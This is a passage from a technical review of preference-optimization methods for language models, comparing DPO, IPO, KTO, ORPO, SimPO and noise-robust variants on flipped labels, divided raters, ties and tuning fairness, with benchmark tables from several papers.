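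The starting model and the data seem to matter more. The two SFT models initially gave short answers and were then trained on UltraFeedback's original pairs, in which the chosen responses tend to be longer. The instruction-tuned models were trained on pairs of their own responses, and for Mistral the chosen and rejected responses were similar in length.

*SimPO* argues that its models do not exploit answer length, because correcting for length raises their win rates. The correction did so for three of the four models. For the fourth, the instruction-tuned Mistral, it lowered SimPO's win rate from 34.8% to 32.1%, while it raised DPO's from 24.9% to 26.8%.

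## What happens when the assumptions about preference data fail?

A policy can learn unintended behavior from preference labels, such as writing long answers because labelers preferred them. Each method needs labels of a particular form and relies on an assumption about how people produce them.

| Method | Data | Assumed model of the rater | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Pairs or rankings, plus unlabelled prompts | Bradley-Terry model of reward | The reward model stays accurate on the policy's new responses |
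| DPO | Pairs | Bradley-Terry model of reward | The labels show how strongly people prefer a response |
| ORPO | Pairs | **None stated** | Every chosen response is worth imitating |
| CPL | Pairs of behaviour segments | Bradley-Terry form, with regret in place of reward | People judge decisions and not results |
| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | Gains and losses around a reference point | "Good" means the same for every prompt and user |
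| RSO | Pairs, used to train the ranker | Bradley-Terry model, through the ranker | The ranker judges the SFT model's responses correctly |

Raheja and Pochhi list "odds ratio" as ORPO's preference model, but the odds ratio is a quantity in ORPO's loss, not a model of how people choose.

### Labels that never disagree

If 80% of people prefer the first response in a pair, a single label still makes the preference look unanimous, and the Bradley-Terry model can fit a unanimous preference only with an infinite gap in reward. Even with three raters, all three would pick the first response 51% of the time. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when everyone prefers one of two responses, DPO's best policy never produces the other, whatever the value of β, which sets how strongly the policy is held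 to the reference model.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" suggests that RLHF overfits less than DPO to pairs in which one response always wins, because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. With a reward gap of 3 and β = 1, for example, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of producing the better response by about 20. RSO also uses a reward model, but converts its judgements into one hard label per pair before training the policy. With the logistic loss, the policy's gap between the two responses can then grow without limit, whereas RSO's hinge loss stops widening it at 1/η.

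Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the quantity that RLHF and DPO maximise. They write a more general objective, in which p(y ≻ y′) is the share of people who prefer y to y′, and μ is the distribution that the compared responses come from:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, choosing Ψ(q) = log(q/(1−q)), where q is a response's win rate, gives the same best policy as RLHF and DPO. This function has no upper limit, and raising the win rate from 99% to 99.9% increases it by 2.3, while raising the win rate from 50% to 60% increases it by only 0.4. IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, so the same improvements add 0.009 and 0.1. No response can score above 1, so the KL penalty remains effective.

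Suppose there are two responses, equally likely under both μ and the reference model, and everyone prefers the first. IPO's best policy gives the first response a probability of σ(0.5/β), which is 0.99 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10. DPO's best policy gives it a probability of 1 in all three cases.

IPO reaches this policy with a squared loss on the gap in implied reward. Each labelled pair counts twice, once in each order. The target is 1/β for the preferred order and 0 for the reverse, so the loss is smallest when the gap is 1/(2β). Raheja and Pochhi give a version that targets a gap of 1/β, so the same β pulls the policy less strongly towards the reference model. If several people label the same pair and a share p of them choose the first response, the best gap is (2p−1)/(2β) under IPO and log(p/(1−p))/β under DPO. The table shows both for β = 0.1.

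| Share choosing the first response | Best gap, DPO | Best gap, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100%, or a single label | No limit | 5.0 |

The worked pair's gap of 5 already equals IPO's target. If the gap grew to 10, DPO's loss would fall from 0.474 to 0.313, while IPO's would rise from 0 to 25.

A policy can reach the target and still favour the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a pair with zero IPO loss stays wrongly ranked if the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough. The worked pair stays wrongly ranked because its gap would have to exceed 13 to reverse the order, which requires a β below 0.038. Likelihood displacement also remains possible, because the loss controls only the gap, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with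 Importance Sampling* (2023) points out.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible responses. With three responses and one label for each pair, DPO put all its probability on the overall winner at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when β was large. The benefit is less clear in language models, because in scaling experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, IPO over-optimised much as DPO did.

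### Randomly flipped labels

Some labels are wrong because a rater misread a response or clicked the wrong button. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites an estimate that 25 to 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noise, although such figures probably include some honest disagreement.

With unlimited data, random flips would do little harm. *ROPO* (2024) shows that flipping a fraction ε of the labels moves DPO's best prediction from p to p + (1−2p)ε. At ε = 0.2, a preference of 90% becomes 74%. Every preference moves towards 50%, but none crosses it if fewer than half the labels are flipped. For IPO, flipping labels has the same effect as dividing β by 1−2ε.

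With finite data, flipped labels raise the number of examples needed. In Im and Li's analysis, which assumes a simplified distribution of prompts, this number grows at least in proportion to 1/(1−2ε)², where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. That is about 2.8 times as many examples at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements about behaviours such as a desire to remove safety precautions, with flip rates from 0 to 50%. Accuracy declined similarly for DPO, IPO and SLiC. It held up at higher flip rates for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were far apart in the model's internal representation. These tests measured how well the models ranked held-out pairs and did not assess the text they generated.

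*ROPO* measures the quality of generated text using GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won against reference summaries for TL;DR and against answers from an older OpenAI model for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Model | DPO, 0% flips | 20% | 40% | IPO, 0% flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 88.5 | 87.3 | 82.9 |
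| UltraFeedback | Llama-2 7B | 60.5 | 56.2 | 54.0 | 59.8 | 55.4 | 50.1 |
| Alpaca Comparison | Mistral 7B | 69.8 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 68.7 | 64.6 | 61.7 |
| Alpaca Comparison | Llama-2 7B | 51.1 | 46.1 | 44.7 | 51.8 | 50.6 | 49.6 |
| TL;DR | Mistral 7B | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 | 62.0 | 57.0 | 45.2 |
| TL;DR | Llama-2 7B | 56.8 | 42.4 | 35.2 | 54.2 | 50.8 | 51.6 |

At 40% flips, IPO is ahead of DPO in three of the six rows and behind in the other three, so a finite target evidently gives no reliable protection against wrong labels. One possible reason is that IPO's squared loss is sensitive to outliers, because its gradient grows with the distance from the target, whereas DPO's gradient has an upper limit. If the policy has correctly learned the target gap of 5 and the same pair then appears with its label reversed, the policy is 10 away from the new target, and the gradient is twice as large as for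 an unlearned pair.

*ROPO* mixes DPO's loss with 1 − σ(z), the shape that KTO uses. On UltraFeedback with Mistral, the score for this mixture alone fell from 89.2% to 86.3% as the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 40%, a loss of 2.9 points compared with DPO's 7.9. This supports the theory that symmetric losses tolerate random errors. The comparison is slightly uneven because DPO's score at 0% is the published result of Zephyr-β, not a new training run.

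There is less evidence for other losses. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with SimPO, and the model's average score on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard fell from 24.9 to 23.1 when the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 20%. None of these experiments tested ORPO's response to flipped labels, but it might degrade mildly. With a small λ, ORPO mainly imitates the chosen response, so a flipped label makes it imitate the slightly worse of two answers.

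Several variants of DPO try to correct for flips. Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats every label as wrong with probability ε, and robust DPO (rDPO) rescales the loss so that its average over random flips equals the clean loss. With ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) and z for β times the gap, they are

$$\ell_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z), \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

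Both require a known ε and treat all pairs alike. Newer methods assess each pair separately. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the policy's current margin to estimate whether a label is correct, reversed or a tie, then mixes the DPO loss, the reversed DPO loss and a loss that shrinks the margin. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) presents RW-DPO, which gives each label a weight between 0 (reversed) and 1 (trusted) and lowers the weight only when the policy clearly contradicts the label.

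Luo and colleagues compared all of these on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. The table shows percentage win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, judged by a reward model and averaged over three runs.

| Method | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
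| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO did not get worse as the flip rate rose, but detecting flipped pairs doesn't seem to be the main reason. With 20% of pairs flipped, only 20% of PLC-DPO's correction fell on flipped pairs, as it would if spread evenly across all pairs. For RW-DPO the share was 43%, which is better than chance. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, so they may work largely by weakening the updates on pairs that are hard for the policy, much as KTO's loss does. However, Cho and colleagues report better detection for PLC-DPO. In their test at 20% flips, its weights ranked a flipped pair as more suspicious than an unflipped one 73% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with an even spread.

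Cho and colleagues ran their own noise test on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark. When trained with 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO won 61.9% of comparisons with DPO trained on clean labels, and ROPO won 56.9%. With so few prompts, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. Cho and colleagues also tested KTO and RSO, but only without added flips.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any method can detect flipped labels. Even if the true reward gap d is known, and flipped and correct labels are equally common, the error rate in classifying a single label is at least 1/(1+e^|d|). If 73% of people prefer a response, the error rate is at least 27%, because a label that goes against the majority could easily reflect the annotator's real preference. Identifying every flip among 20,000 pairs would require a gap of about 10 in every pair, which means that fewer than one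 person in 20,000 would prefer the lower-reward response.

Knowing who gave each label helps. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates each rater's reliability and combines it with the policy's own prediction. If a rater is right 90% of the time and the policy gives the label a probability of 20%, the label has a 69% chance of being correct. If the policy gives it only 5%, that chance falls to 32%, and the reversed label gets more weight. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 raters, RE-PO raised DPO's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On UltraFeedback prompts without rater identities, it raised the scores of DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO by 1.3 to 7.0 points. Cho and colleagues could not reproduce such gains. In their noise test, RE-PO scored 38.8% with 30% of labels flipped, well below DPO trained on clean labels.

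### Cycles and divided raters

RE-PO treats a rater as unreliable if their choices often conflict with the policy's preferences. A careful rater with unusual tastes would therefore look the same as a careless one. This problem arises because DPO and RLHF fit one reward function to all raters.

Suppose three equal-sized groups of raters rank three responses, A, B and C. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each group is consistent, but two-thirds of all raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No single reward function can match all three majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A.

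The policy DPO learns here depends on which pairs the dataset contains. If it contains all three pairs equally often, DPO's loss is lowest when all implied rewards are equal, so the best policy is the reference model, even though every rater has firm preferences. If it contains only the pairs A–B and B–C, DPO fits a reward gap of 0.69 to each and predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, but only 33% do.

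IPO does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) credits it with modelling preferences that form cycles. But its best policy still gives each response a single score, which is the response's average chance of beating one drawn from μ (*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, 2024). In the three-group example, all three scores are 0.5, so IPO also returns the reference model.

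Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that DPO and IPO favoured different responses in an example with four responses. The first beats the second 99% of the time, the second beats the third 75% of the time, and the third beats the first 75% of the time. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. If a response's comparison with itself counts as a tie, the fourth has the highest average win rate, 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the first. IPO favoured the fourth, while DPO favoured the first. They attribute DPO's result to the first response's 99% win rate over the second.

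That explanation is incomplete. If every pair is equally common, DPO's loss is lowest when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so the fitted rewards rank the responses in the same order as their average win rates. With the uniform reference model used here, DPO should then favour the fourth response as well. The first could rank highest if the data contained far more comparisons between it and the second than between other pairs.

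The response with the highest average win rate can still lose to another response head to head. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. A wins against every rival, but B has the higher average because it almost always beats C. With a uniform reference model and equally common pairs, both DPO and IPO would favour B. Nash learning, which Raheja and Pochhi describe, instead looks for an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. That policy always produces A here, and in the three-group example it produces each response a third of the time. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), earlier work showed that training IPO on fresh pairs from the current policy amounts to finding such an equilibrium by self-play.

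Pooling pairs also removes information about who disagrees with whom. If half the raters rank the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits 50:50, and B is an obvious compromise. Every pair also splits 50:50 if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, but then A is the compromise. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairs alone cannot identify such groups and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Records of several choices by the same person would also distinguish the two cases, but most public datasets do not include them.

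Strong disagreement among raters can look like indifference in pooled data. If 60% of raters firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, the data are the same as if every rater only slightly preferred A. DPO and RLHF fit a small reward gap in both cases. KTO, with equal weights and a fixed reference point, eventually favors A, the majority choice, in both.

### Converting one kind of feedback into another

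Developers often have one kind of feedback and want to use a method that needs another. UltraFeedback, for example, began as scores for individual responses. Developers turned these into pairs of responses for DPO, then split the pairs into single responses labelled good or bad for KTO. The table shows the results of these conversions for three invented pairs of ratings on a ten-point scale.

| Ratings | As a preference pair | Pair split into labels | Labels from a threshold of 5 |
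|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | First preferred | Good, bad | Good, good |
| 7 and 3 | First preferred | Good, bad | Good, bad |
| 3 and 2 | First preferred | Good, bad | Bad, bad |

DPO receives the same label for all three pairs. Splitting the pairs into separate good and bad examples for KTO adds errors, because a response rated 8 is labelled bad and one rated 3 is labelled good. KTO then lowers the probability of the better response and raises that of the worse one. Labelling responses by a rating threshold avoids this error, but it gives both responses in the first pair the same label, and likewise in the last pair, so their order is lost. It also treats the difference between 5.1 and 4.9 the same as the difference between 10 and 1.

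When two responses are equally good or equally bad, the preference label is arbitrary, but DPO also tries to widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses in these pairs. If both are good, this makes a good response less likely. ORPO and CPO also train the policy to imitate a bad response when both are bad, because their losses include an SFT term on the chosen response.

Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose two responses had equal scores. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points, so ties hurt DPO more than PLC-DPO, which can treat a pair as uninformative. RE-PO, which has no separate category for ties, won only 51.6% of comparisons with DPO at the 30% level. On the original data, removing PLC-DPO's treatment of ties lowered its average win rate on four benchmarks only from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing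 its ability to reverse labels lowered it to 51.6%.

KTO may handle such pairs better than its conversion errors suggest. When *SeaPO* (2025) trained models on pairs in which both responses could be correct, DPO's results fluctuated slightly and KTO's improved modestly. When it deliberately added errors to the rejected responses, DPO improved by almost 4 points, and KTO did better still. The added errors turned arbitrary labels into correct ones, which helps with either loss.

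Turning good and bad labels into pairs wastes data because each pair needs one good and one bad response to the same prompt. If users marked 90% of responses as good, and each prompt had two responses with independent labels, only 18% of prompts would provide a pair. DPO could not use the other 82%, whereas KTO could train on every label.

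## Does any of these methods beat DPO under equal tuning?

Papers that propose a new preference loss usually report that it beats DPO. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight losses over similar grids of settings, none clearly beat DPO on length-corrected scores, and several did worse. The findings differ because researchers often tune their own method over a better range than they use for the baselines, they start from different models, and many automated judges favour long answers.

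### A benchmark with a clear winner

*SimPO* compares its loss with eight others in four settings. Two settings start from Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B after SFT on UltraChat, and train on UltraFeedback's original pairs. The other two start from released, instruction-tuned versions of these models. For those, the researchers sampled five responses to each prompt from the model itself and used PairRM, a small ranking model, to pick the best and the worst.

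Each cell in the table gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate, then the Arena-Hard win rate, in percent. The CPO figures come from the paper's appendix, because the main results table appears to swap the rows of several baselines.

| Loss | Mistral 7B after SFT | Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | Llama-3 8B after SFT | Llama-3 8B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.4 / 1.3 | 17.1 / 12.6 | 6.2 / 3.3 | 26.0 / 22.3 |
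| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 40.3 / 32.6 |
| IPO | 11.8 / 7.5 | 20.3 / 16.2 | 14.4 / 17.8 | 35.6 / 30.5 |
| CPO | 9.8 / 5.8 | 23.8 / 22.6 | 12.3 / 11.6 | 28.9 / 28.8 |
| KTO | 13.1 / 5.6 | 24.5 / 17.9 | 14.2 / 12.5 | 33.1 / 26.4 |
| ORPO | 14.7 / 7.0 | 24.5 / 20.8 | 12.2 / 10.8 | 28.5 / 25.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 | 22.0 / 23.4 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

SimPO leads DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.8 to 6.4 points. The standard error of each win rate is 1.0 to 1.4 points, so none of these leads is likely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. On Arena-Hard, SimPO's lead is also clear in three settings, but on the instruction-tuned Llama it is only 1.2 points and the confidence intervals overlap. DPO scores higher on AlpacaEval 2 than IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO in all four settings. Its lead over ORPO ranges from 0.4 points, which is noise, to 11.8 points.

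The ranking changes on mathematics. The next table gives GSM8K scores for the same models. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so each score has a standard error of up to 1.4 points.

| Model | Start | DPO | KTO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 28.1 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 42.2 | 22.2 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 40.5 | 40.3 | 38.8 | 36.9 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3 8B after SFT | 46.3 | 38.7 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 31.5 |
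| Llama-3 8B, instruction-tuned | 68.7 | 49.8 | 57.0 | 64.6 | 50.7 |

ORPO beats DPO by 11 to 20 points in three of the four settings. KTO beats DPO in two, including Mistral after SFT, where Ethayarajh and colleagues had found a similar lead, but it has no advantage on Llama-3 after SFT. The loss that scores best on chat is therefore often not the one that best preserves mathematical ability, so a single ranking of these methods would depend on how much weight each benchmark gets.

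On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, KTO and SimPO each score above DPO in three of four settings. Except for SimPO's 6-point lead on Llama-3 after SFT, these leads are under 4 points and could be noise. TruthfulQA is also only a narrow test of honesty. The researchers note that UltraFeedback mainly rewards helpfulness and that SimPO has no explicit safety constraint.

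### How well did they tune the baselines?

The SimPO researchers searched four learning rates for every method and warned that earlier work may have reported weak baselines for lack of tuning. But their searches differed in size. For SimPO, they tried two values of β and six margins, which gives up to 48 combinations with the learning rates. For DPO, CPO and KTO, they tried three values of β each, or 12 combinations per method.

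Picking the best of more runs inflates a score, but here the effect is far smaller than SimPO's leads. If all settings were equally good and each score had independent noise of one point, the best of 48 runs would exceed the best of 12 by about 0.6 points on average.

The search range probably mattered more. Gorbatovski and colleagues later used the same two datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and tried much smaller values of β. The table compares the AlpacaEval 2 scores from the two papers.

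| Loss | Range of β, 2024 | Score, 2024 | Best β, 2026 | Score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.01 to 0.1 | 18.2 | 0.003 | 26.8 |
| IPO | 0.01 to 1 | 14.4 | 0.001 | 28.2 |
| ORPO | None (equivalent to 1) | 12.2 | 0.5 | 28.3 |
| SimPO | 2 to 2.5 | 22.0 | 1.0 | 27.7 |

For DPO and IPO, the best value was lower than any tried in the 2024 search. ORPO went from the lowest score of the four to the highest. Both papers started ORPO from an SFT model, but the later one dropped the SFT term from ORPO's loss and added a temperature. SimPO gained least, 5.7 points, perhaps because its inventors had already found good settings for it. The two papers' scores aren't directly comparable, because the later paper used a newer version of Llama and a different learning rate for SFT, and its SFT model started at 10.3% instead of 6.2%. A better start could explain some of the rise for every loss, but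 not the change in order.

The 2024 search may also have tuned KTO poorly. KTO's inventors recommend a learning rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's. If 5 × 10⁻⁷ suits DPO, KTO's range would be 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, but the search tried nothing above 10⁻⁶ for any method. The SimPO researchers also trained KTO with Adam, whereas the original KTO experiments used RMSProp.

This can happen without bad faith, because people who develop a loss have usually spent months learning which settings suit it, whereas they tune the baselines over a standard grid. The ORPO experiments had the same weakness, with DPO's β fixed at 0.1 throughout.

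### Long answers and better labels

An automated judge that favours longer answers can reverse a ranking. On the instruction-tuned Mistral, CPO had a higher raw win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (28.8% against 24.9%), but its answers were 79% longer. Correcting for length puts DPO ahead, 26.8% to 23.8%. The Arena-Hard scores in this comparison had no such correction. CPO led DPO there by 6.3 points with answers 57% longer, so its lead may reflect length more than quality.

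The preference labels can matter as much as the loss. The SimPO paper repeated the experiment on the instruction-tuned Llama, labelling the preference pairs with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, instead of PairRM. DPO's length-corrected win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, a larger gain than SimPO's original lead over DPO. IPO rose by 11.2 points and ORPO by 9.6, but KTO by only 1.0.

*SimPO* concludes that a strong starting model and better data make the losses perform more alike. Its results only partly support this. SimPO's lead over DPO in raw win rate fell from 2.6 points to zero, but its lead in length-corrected win rate grew from 4.4 to 5.5 points because DPO's answers had become longer.

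### Eight losses under one procedure

For every loss, Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT followed by one epoch of preference training. They tried at least six values of β for each loss, generally with four learning rates, and used about 651 GPU-days in total. The chat experiments used UltraChat and UltraFeedback with Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For mathematics, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B on about 53,000 pairs of worked solutions and checked the models' answers without a judge model.

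Four of the losses are pairwise: DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, which here has no SFT term. The researchers class the other four as pointwise:

- ASFT, the relative of ORPO that scores each response separately
- APO-Zero, which raises the sigmoid of the scaled implied reward for the chosen response and lowers it for the rejected one
- NCA, which treats the implied rewards as the outputs of a classifier
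- Cal-DPO, which pulls the implied reward towards 1/(2β) for the chosen response and −1/(2β) for the rejected one

Cal-DPO also keeps a pairwise term like DPO's, so it is really a mixture.

In the table, the ± figures are standard errors for AlpacaEval 2 and standard deviations across four seeds for mathematics. The brackets after the Arena-Hard scores contain 95% confidence intervals. The mathematics score is the average over six benchmarks.

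| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.02 ± 0.34 | 10.27 ± 0.54 | 2.6 (2.1–3.2) | 22.16 ± 0.19 | 23.99 ± 0.13 |
| DPO | 11.43 ± 0.58 | 26.82 ± 0.77 | 19.0 (17.1–20.8) | 30.17 ± 0.33 | 32.78 ± 0.35 |
| IPO | 11.24 ± 0.60 | 28.18 ± 0.83 | 19.1 (17.5–20.6) | 29.96 ± 0.35 | 32.27 ± 0.25 |
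| SimPO | 10.56 ± 0.44 | 27.65 ± 0.77 | 21.5 (19.6–23.4) | 28.92 ± 0.39 | 31.48 ± 0.08 |
| ORPO | 10.67 ± 0.50 | 28.25 ± 0.71 | 20.9 (18.9–22.9) | 29.66 ± 0.10 | 32.77 ± 0.66 |
| APO-Zero | 10.36 ± 0.53 | 23.15 ± 0.76 | 17.3 (15.5–19.1) | 28.37 ± 0.20 | 30.81 ± 0.12 |
| NCA | 10.33 ± 0.53 | 23.21 ± 0.80 | 15.1 (13.6–16.7) | 28.61 ± 0.27 | 30.79 ± 0.17 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.62 ± 0.57 | 23.19 ± 0.82 | 15.2 (13.7–16.8) | 29.36 ± 0.44 | 30.97 ± 0.31 |
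| ASFT | 10.63 ± 0.55 | 20.82 ± 0.79 | 13.5 (11.9–15.0) | 29.03 ± 0.33 | 30.78 ± 0.11 |

With the 3-billion-parameter Llama, no loss differs from DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by more than about 1.4 standard errors of the difference. When the same model summarised 500 Reddit posts, seven of the eight losses won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons. The eighth, ASFT, won 87.2%, about two standard errors below DPO.

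With the 8-billion-parameter model, the largest lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is ORPO's 1.4 points, or 1.4 standard errors. SimPO leads DPO by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, which is close to the usual threshold for significance, but one such result is unsurprising when seven loss functions are compared with DPO on several benchmarks. The pointwise loss functions are much more clearly behind DPO, trailing it on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.6 to 6.0 points, more than three standard errors in every case.

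ORPO beats DPO by 4.9 points, or 2.7 standard errors, in the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate. The lead shrinks to 1.4 points after the length correction, so much of it probably comes from longer answers.

ORPO's top score also depended heavily on finding the right settings. Its three best configurations on the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 25.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, while DPO's averaged 26.2% with a standard deviation of 0.7. The researchers note that losses with a reference model were less prone to a drop in quality across the grid, although their peak scores were no higher. Someone who can do only a few training runs may therefore get better results from DPO or IPO than the table suggests.

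On mathematics, no loss scores higher than DPO at either size. SimPO trails DPO by 1.3 points at 14 billion parameters. Most of this gap comes from Minerva, one of the six benchmarks, where SimPO scores 18.2% and DPO scores 23.7%.

The tuning was not perfectly equal. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, SimPO was run at only one learning rate, and DPO and IPO were not run at the lowest. The range of learning rates may also have been too narrow. DPO did best on that model at 10⁻⁶, the highest rate in the grid, while six of the eight losses did best on Mistral at 3 × 10⁻⁷, the lowest. Each configuration was trained only once, so the error figures leave out variation between runs and understate how uncertain the small differences are.

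### Why pairwise losses did better

The researchers tested the split between pairwise and pointwise losses by comparing it with all 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the actual split gave the largest difference between groups on every chat measure: 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, 4.9 on Arena-Hard and 0.25 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. The p-value is 1/70 (0.014), the lowest possible in this test. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the difference was clear on Arena-Hard (1.4 points) but not on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 (0.5 points) or MT-Bench (0.01).

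If the researchers noticed the split only after seeing the Llama scores, these p-values are too low. The mathematics results independently support the split at 14 billion parameters, where all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones, by 1.5 points on average. At 7 billion, the two groups' scores overlap.

A more direct test keeps the score of each response the same and changes only the loss. The researchers did this with two more scores, one from AlphaPO, a relative of SimPO, and one from a version of DPO with a different divergence. At 14 billion parameters, the pairwise loss reached 31.6% and the pointwise loss 29.2% with AlphaPO's score, and 28.4% and 27.5% with the other. ORPO and ASFT also share a score based on log odds but use different losses, and their results differ by 2.0 points. By contrast, DPO and ORPO use different scores in a pairwise loss, and their results differ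 by 0.01 points.

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference to prompt-specific bias, meaning that a model may give all responses to one prompt higher scores than all responses to another. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses score 3 and 2 for one prompt, and −2 and −3 for another. The chosen response scores 1 higher in both pairs, so a pairwise logistic loss is 0.313 for each. A pointwise logistic loss trains chosen responses to score above zero and rejected ones below it, and is 2.18 for each pair. Moving the scores in each pair to 0.5 and −0.5 would lower the pointwise loss to 0.95 without improving the ranking.

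The gradient shows the same thing. In a pairwise loss, the pushes on the two scores are equal and opposite, so there is no net push on the pair. For the worked pair, ASFT pushes the chosen response's log odds up with a weight of 0.632 and the rejected one's down with a weight of 0.301, which leaves a net upward push of 0.331. A model with limited capacity then uses some of that capacity to shift scores by prompt instead of to tell good responses from bad.

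To test this, the researchers trained tiny networks, with one to eight hidden units, on 2,000 artificial prompts. For about half the prompts, they added the same bonus to both responses. Without the bonus, all losses ranked responses equally well. With it, the losses were hard to tell apart with one hidden unit, pairwise losses did better with three, and all losses did well with more than four. So the gap appeared only when the task was hard but not impossible for the network.

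The paper reports the same pattern in the language models. On UltraFeedback, the methods differed little for the 3-billion-parameter Llama but clearly for the 8-billion-parameter model, and they hardly differed on the easier summarisation task. The individual mathematics benchmarks also fit the pattern. For Qwen 14B, pairwise losses scored 54 to 55% on MATH500 and pointwise losses 50 to 51%. Cal-DPO was slightly ahead of DPO on the easier GSM8K, and every loss scored below 3% on the 2024 AIME competition problems.

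The theory establishes what the losses reward, and the toy experiment shows that this can affect accuracy. It is less certain that this explains the gap in large models, because the researchers matched network sizes to language models after seeing the results. If their explanation is right, the gap should close again once a model is large enough for the task, but they did not test one that large.

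### What this suggests about KTO

Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test KTO, but one of their losses is almost the same. If developers split a pair into a good and a bad example, weight them equally and set KTO's reference point to zero, the two losses add up to

$$\big[1-\sigma(\beta h_w)\big] + \sigma(\beta h_l)$$

This is APO-Zero's loss plus 1, so both have the same gradient. APO-Zero trailed DPO by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and by 2.0 points on mathematics with Qwen 14B. It had the highest win rate on Reddit summaries, but its 1.4-point lead over DPO is within the noise.

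Standard KTO estimates its reference point from a whole batch, which can correct for a general drift in the implied rewards but not for offsets that differ between prompts. KTO therefore probably has the same disadvantage on paired data. Its lower AlpacaEval 2 scores in the SimPO benchmark are consistent with this, although the doubts about its learning rate weaken that evidence. The comparison doesn't apply to unpaired data.

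### A collapse under ORPO

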